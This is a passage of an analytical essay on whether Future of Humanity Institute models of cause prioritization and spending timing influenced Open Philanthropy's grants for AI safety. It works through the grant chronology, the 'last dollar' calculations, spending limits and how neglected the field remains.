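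One of its worked examples is a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimate the chances that the scanner passes its tests, that regulators use it, and that they then get lead out of the paint. Multiplying these through gives an expected cut of 0.16% in the harm that lead does worldwide, or about 23,000 years of healthy life. The project costs $350,000, so it produces around 6,500 units per dollar and passes easily. A project with a 10% chance of producing 30,000 units per dollar would also pass.

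This method and Cotton-Barratt's model both use logarithms, but that isn't evidence that the funder borrowed from the model. The funder's logarithm describes how much people gain from extra income, while Cotton-Barratt's describes how the chance of solving a problem grows with the resources spent on it. Economists had long used logarithms for income, and equalizing marginal returns is a textbook rule.

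For an unfamiliar problem, the organization often can't estimate returns directly because it doesn't yet know what a grant would pay for. Instead it uses importance, neglectedness and tractability, which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* calls "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness. For lead poisoning, for example, Open Philanthropy used an estimate that lead kills about 900,000 people and causes the loss of 22 million years of healthy life each year. Philanthropists were spending roughly $10 million a year on the problem, or 45 cents for each healthy year lost, about a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. There was also evidence that the problem was tractable. After a campaign against lead pigment in turmeric in Bangladesh, the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

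The 45-cent figure combines scale and neglectedness but leaves out tractability. In the formula kB/z, the organization compares B/z first and considers k afterwards, which is close to what Halstead recommended. It has found tractability the hardest of the three to judge, since many causes fall in a vague middle range. The practice is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's earlier argument that k usually varies less than the other factors, but a funder who can't measure k has a reason to leave it until last even without knowing his work.

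Nearly all of this concerns global health. Coefficient Giving writes that "similar principles" guide its other work, but a funding bar measured in income and health is hard to apply to an AI safety grant, where most of the possible benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe.

### Which came first

The order of events rules out the simplest story, in which FHI supplied the criteria and the funder adopted them.

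| Year | FHI models | Funders' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | | GiveWell Labs begins choosing causes systematically |
| 2013 | | GiveWell looks for importance, tractability and room for more funding |
| 2014 | Ord on the timing of labour; Cotton-Barratt on problems of unknown difficulty | |
| 2015 | Cotton-Barratt on early and late AI | Open Philanthropy co-funds a first round of AI safety grants |
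| 2016 | | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority |
| 2017 | | First major Open Philanthropy grant to FHI |
| 2018 | | Open Philanthropy plans to put at least half its capital into long-term causes; second major grant to FHI |

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had criticized foundations for giving little thought to their choice of cause. *Strategic cause selection* (Karnofsky, 2012) says that most major foundations settle on broad programme areas, such as American education or the environment, before anything else. Karnofsky guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from this choice. A week later, *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (Karnofsky, 2012) reported that choosing causes had been the main focus of GiveWell Labs for the past few months. This was two years before Cotton-Barratt noticed that his own formula contained the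 same three factors.

Funders' criteria are at least as likely to have influenced FHI's models as the reverse, since Cotton-Barratt already knew those criteria. FHI could still have given funders a reason to rank AI safety highly, or a view about when to spend.

### The 2016 case for AI risk

In an earlier short investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy thought that AI systems able to do most of the cognitive work people do could plausibly arrive this century. In 2015 it helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants, though Elon Musk provided most of the money.

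The commitment became much larger in 2016, when Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a higher priority that year than any other focus area, measured mainly by senior staff time. He organized the case under the three criteria. On importance, he gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. On neglectedness, he knew of no private funder of similar size to Musk that focused on the risks. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, since the technology might also be more than a century away.

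Some of this closely resembles Cotton-Barratt's report of the previous year, which also drew a line at 20 years and used 1% as a reasonable probability for the early scenario. The overlap is probably a coincidence, because 20 years is a round number and Karnofsky had his own reason for using it. Philanthropy often takes that long to pay off, so a danger within 20 years is already urgent for a philanthropist. Without a real chance of AI in that period, he would still have made AI a focus area, but a less prominent one.

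Karnofsky's reasoning is closest to these models in his view of early research. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that future AI would be so different from present systems that safety work done now would probably be irrelevant, which is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness. He changed his mind partly because the argument is weaker if AI comes within 20 years, and he thought the stakes in that scenario were high enough to deserve attention by themselves. Cotton-Barratt's formula contains the same comparison, in the ratio n(S)/n(L). Karnofsky's other reason was that he had talked to more people about open technical problems and now thought much of the work was worth doing however long AI took.

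If the models influenced what Open Philanthropy funded, this idea is the most likely example, though it would also occur fairly naturally to anyone who had just raised their estimate of the chance that AI comes soon. The main text of the post mentions FHI only as the home of Bostrom's strategic work and as a staff member's former employer. It doesn't give Ord's or Cotton-Barratt's models as reasons for the decision.

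Karnofsky also wanted more people thinking about the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds. He expected this to be useful even if none of the early projects worked. Ord had similarly recommended growing the field before doing specialist research, but Karnofsky didn't put the two in sequence. He thought the field could grow only if researchers had concrete technical problems to work on, and would grow best if their work was plausibly useful. His precedents came from the history of philanthropy and from Open Philanthropy's own work on subjects such as immigration policy, where it also steadily supported fields that would take years to have an effect.

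He was fairly open about possible flaws in the case, and acknowledged that the effective altruism community and the organization's closest technical advisers might have formed an echo chamber. His staff tried to include sceptics among the 35 AI researchers they asked for conversations, and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few well-known researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk. The conversations raised his opinion of the cause slightly, which seems about right given that those researchers did not take part.

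### The last dollar

A funder that saves money needs to know how much good that money will do later. Open Philanthropy called this the question of the "last dollar", meaning the value of the money it would spend last from its present capital. A grant today should do more good per dollar than that. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set out the first version of this policy. It compared grants with cash given directly to very poor people, which could absorb very large sums at any time in the next couple of decades, and it kept total giving below 5% of capital a year.

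The policy changed within a year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, kept the 5% limit but raised his estimate of the last dollar's value. He imagined four developments that might each reveal billions of dollars' worth of better opportunities: a discovery that AI or pandemics needed far more money, a change of view about the value of the far future, a change of view about animals, and something nobody had thought of. If each had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, there was a 34% chance that at least one would happen.

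This makes the last dollar worth at least 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to those charities today. The other three possibilities alone give about 1.4, so the result doesn't depend on AI. The assumption that the possibilities are independent matters much more. Someone who came to care more about the far future would probably also see more good opportunities in AI safety, so the possibilities may well occur together. If all four always occurred together, with a 10% chance of doing so, and the money otherwise went to cash transfers a fifth as good as the top charities, the last dollar would be worth only 0.7 times as much as a dollar given to those charities today. Karnofsky called his conclusion tentative and unstable.

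Taken alone, it meant giving as little as possible to GiveWell's charities that year, but he recommended $50 million, about the same as the year before. He didn't want to cut grants sharply whenever his views changed, since charities and other donors had to plan around the grants. He also thought it would be wrong to give almost nothing to well-established ways of helping poor people in order to save for more speculative work. The organization planned to revisit allocations about once a year and make any cuts slowly. At that pace, even a model that persuaded everyone might not noticeably change the totals for several years, and by then other things would have changed too.

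The 5% limit is a good test of the models' influence because several of the timing models recommend a particular spending rate. In the simplest version of Trammell's formula, that rate equals the funder's discount rate. Nobody at Open Philanthropy appears to have calculated the limit from a discount rate. The stated reason was that the organization wanted to give a "relatively small percentage" while it was learning, and that this phrase "maps intuitively to 5%". Karnofsky's minimum of a 10% chance of transformative AI over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, and adding the 2% used earlier for other dangers gives a discount rate of 2.5%. A 5% rate would have required a 3% yearly chance of transformative AI, or about 46% over 20 years. Open Philanthropy's actual giving was well below the 5% limit.

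One obstacle was how other donors respond, which the FHI models mostly leave out. If Open Philanthropy always filled a good charity's whole funding gap, other donors would have a reason to stay away from its causes. It preferred to pay what it regarded as its fair share, whatever the others did. Karnofsky later thought he had spent too much of 2016 on this question and too little on the value of its last dollar. The critic Hoffman argued in *GiveWell* that the original post had confused which programmes a donor should fund with when to fund each of them. The argument was about GiveWell's charities, but it also applies to AI safety, because a donor can think the cause excellent and still expect to spend the money better in five years.

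### Buckets instead of a single ranking

By January 2018, Open Philanthropy had given up on judging every cause by a single benchmark, which would probably have meant giving nearly all its money to the causes favored by whichever worldview implied the largest benefits. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's welfare counts 1% as much as a person's, and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. Its expected weight is 0.5% of a person's, so improving the lives of 300,000 chickens is better than doing the same for 1,000 people. Open Philanthropy was reluctant to base all its giving on so uncertain an estimate, and planned to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for giving now or later.

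It expected at least half of all its capital to go to buckets concerned with the long-term future, in which reducing global catastrophic risks was among the most promising work. About 10% would go to straightforward charity. The division had no formula behind it. Staff might each fill in their own values for the key inputs and compare medians, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. (Cotton-Barratt had also collected his colleagues' estimates and used the medians. Open Philanthropy took the practice from GiveWell.)

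The formula kB/z can rank causes only if B has the same units for all of them, and Coefficient Giving had decided not to use one set of units. Even in principle, then, the formula could have given only limited guidance on the largest choices. It could still have been used to compare AI with pandemics inside a long-term bucket, but the organization seems not to have been close to doing even that. Its *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* warned that reasonably detailed and solid expectations about allocations could take many years to develop.

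The plan was to increase giving gradually, with a peak that might be ten or more years away. If the chance of transformative AI was 0.5% a year, waiting ten years meant only a 5% chance of being too late. Ord's 2026 forecast of a one in five chance within five years makes such a wait much riskier. A funder who sped up giving between the plan and that forecast would be doing what the timing models recommend, but the change in forecast would be enough to explain it.

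Trammell's work has had the clearest influence on decisions about timing. In 2024 Open Philanthropy mentioned that it had built a model to weigh spending sooner against spending later, drawing on research by Trammell and others. This is a documented link to a formal model, but Trammell's work came from the Global Priorities Institute, not FHI, and Open Philanthropy mentioned it in connection with global health. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund puts Trammell's advice to patient donors into practice by investing donations for use in the distant future. This approach is a poor guide to spending on AI safety, because a donor who expects AI within a few decades has good reason not to wait that long.

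### What the grant totals can show

Open Philanthropy finished investigating less than $20 million of grants in 2015 and expected more than $100 million in 2016. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, an interview by William MacAskill, Karnofsky said it was giving a little over $100 million a year and that he expected this to grow later. These figures cover every cause, including GiveWell's charities, so most of the early rise could have come from causes other than AI safety. Karnofsky attributed the low spending in the first years to a lack of staff and knowledge.

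According to its programme page in May 2024, Open Philanthropy had made more than 240 grants for AI alone. This count shows that the organization took the subject seriously for years, but it can't be used to test the timing models, which predict the share of capital spent each year. A test would need annual totals for AI safety spending, the capital available and the organization's own forecasts at the time. It would also have to account for the organization's habit of changing allocations slowly.

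The grants to FHI itself are better documented. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, according to Sandberg, who calls Open Philanthropy the institute's most important funder. The funding he lists up to 2016 totals a little over £4 million, mostly from the Martin School, so the two grants were worth more than three times what the institute received in its first decade. FHI's researchers had also received $1.8 million from the 2015 grants that Open Philanthropy helped to fund.

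These large grants came too late to have paid for the models, which were published in 2014 and 2015. They are also weak evidence that the models persuaded the funder, because by 2017 FHI had a bestselling book on AI risk and a new programme on AI governance, and either would have been a more obvious reason to support it. FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity for hiring and then froze hiring. Using grant dates to date FHI's research would therefore put some work in the wrong years or count work that never happened.

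In 2018 FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme, led by Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. Sandberg says FHI decided to train people itself because applicants for its jobs were often too narrow in their interests. The programme does look like a model put into practice, though, because Cotton-Barratt had concluded in 2015 that work on distant AI scenarios was useful mainly for attracting more attention and work.

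Spending on AI safety has also changed for reasons that no model included. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 closed the FTX Future Fund a few weeks after Cook and Corlouer's model appeared. In the following years, AI systems improved quickly and forecasters predicted earlier dates for transformative AI. It would be very difficult to isolate the effect of a forum post in spending totals that cover this period.

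### People, judgement and a shortage of projects

Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explained that Open Philanthropy had designed its decision-making process to put major weight on the views of its leaders and programme officers. He said that staff applied its framework for deciding whether to give now or later "very loosely and informally". A formal model could therefore affect a grant only by first persuading someone who made those decisions.

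There were plenty of opportunities for these models to influence funders. Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI safety at FHI, became the programme officer in charge of AI risk. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), he said that the subject was taking up a lot of senior staff time. Karnofsky also singled out Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman for their help with the last dollar. Shulman had written with Bostrom, and Beckstead had co-authored a 2014 FHI report on unprecedented technological risks with Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Ord and others. At least one of the two very likely discussed the models with the people who built them.

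These connections make some influence likely, but they don't show what it was. People from FHI would have brought Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, the institute's habit of asking where extra work matters most, and their friendships, along with the formal models. Sandberg describes effective altruism and FHI as having influenced each other. A funder and a research group that exchange ideas for years tend to reach similar conclusions, so asking which formula was responsible becomes rather artificial. I suspect Karnofsky would have reached much the same view of AI without kB/z, but would have found it harder to do so without the people and arguments around FHI.

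The supply of projects also affected spending. In 2016 Karnofsky saw few AI safety grants that were ready to make. He normally preferred causes where good grants needed little staff time, because his organization had more money than staff capacity. In the models, money usually turns into work at once. But a funder in his position was short of people with time to find or create projects, and the best rate of spending depended on how quickly that capacity could grow. This explains the slow start at least as well as any argument for saving does. It also explains why he put staff time into a cause that could not yet use much money.

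### Whether AI safety is still neglected

Much of the 2016 case rested on how little anyone else was doing. Karnofsky acknowledged that this might change, since several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks and could end up pursuing every useful approach. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and governments have begun to fund some of the work.

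An extra pound does less good as spending on a problem grows, so estimates of its value depend on whose spending is counted. When Open Philanthropy assesses neglectedness, it looks for money aimed at the same problem through channels it might also fund, and typically leaves out private investment. Suppose philanthropists spend £200 million a year on AI safety, while companies and governments spend £800 million. Under logarithmic returns, counting only the philanthropic spending makes an extra pound look five times as valuable as counting all the spending does. Leaving out the companies is reasonable if they work on different problems from the ones a philanthropist would choose, but if they are developing the same safeguards, it makes the field look far more neglected than it is.

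The organization also asks how much attention a problem will probably receive in future without its help. This improves on the simple formula, which uses present spending, and is close to Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, which uses the total expected by the deadline. That total already includes expected growth, so AI safety has become less neglected in this sense only if it has grown faster than people in 2015 thought it would.

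The other terms have changed too. On Ord's 2026 forecast, the chance of AI by 2035 is about 2.2 times what the FHI median implied, though the two forecasts are of slightly different events. If researchers also know enough about the likely systems to make their work twice as relevant, an extra unit of work on the early scenario is as valuable as it was in 2015, even when the expected total amount of work is 4.4 times as large. The doubling of relevance is an assumption, but it seems modest, since researchers can now experiment on the kind of system they are worried about.

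Coefficient Giving no longer treats neglect as a requirement. It has found that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect, but it also looks for gaps in crowded fields that are important enough. Its example is medical research, where cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times the funding, or about 12 times as much per death. Some cancer projects may still be at least as good a use of money, and someone who knows the field well may find one that other funders have missed.

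Similar gaps probably exist within AI safety. A company has good commercial reasons to make its products follow instructions, and weaker ones to pay for independent testing that might show a product is too dangerous to sell. Suppose companies spend £900 million a year on making products follow instructions, and everyone together spends £30 million on independent testing. If the two are equally important and equally tractable, another £1 million does 30 times as much good in independent testing. A philanthropist who looked only at the £930 million total would miss this. Open Philanthropy already looks for work that markets and voters tend to undervalue, and has used that reasoning for immigration policy and for health in poor countries. A funder can use the same reasoning to find neglected work without estimating when AI will arrive, however much the laboratories spend.
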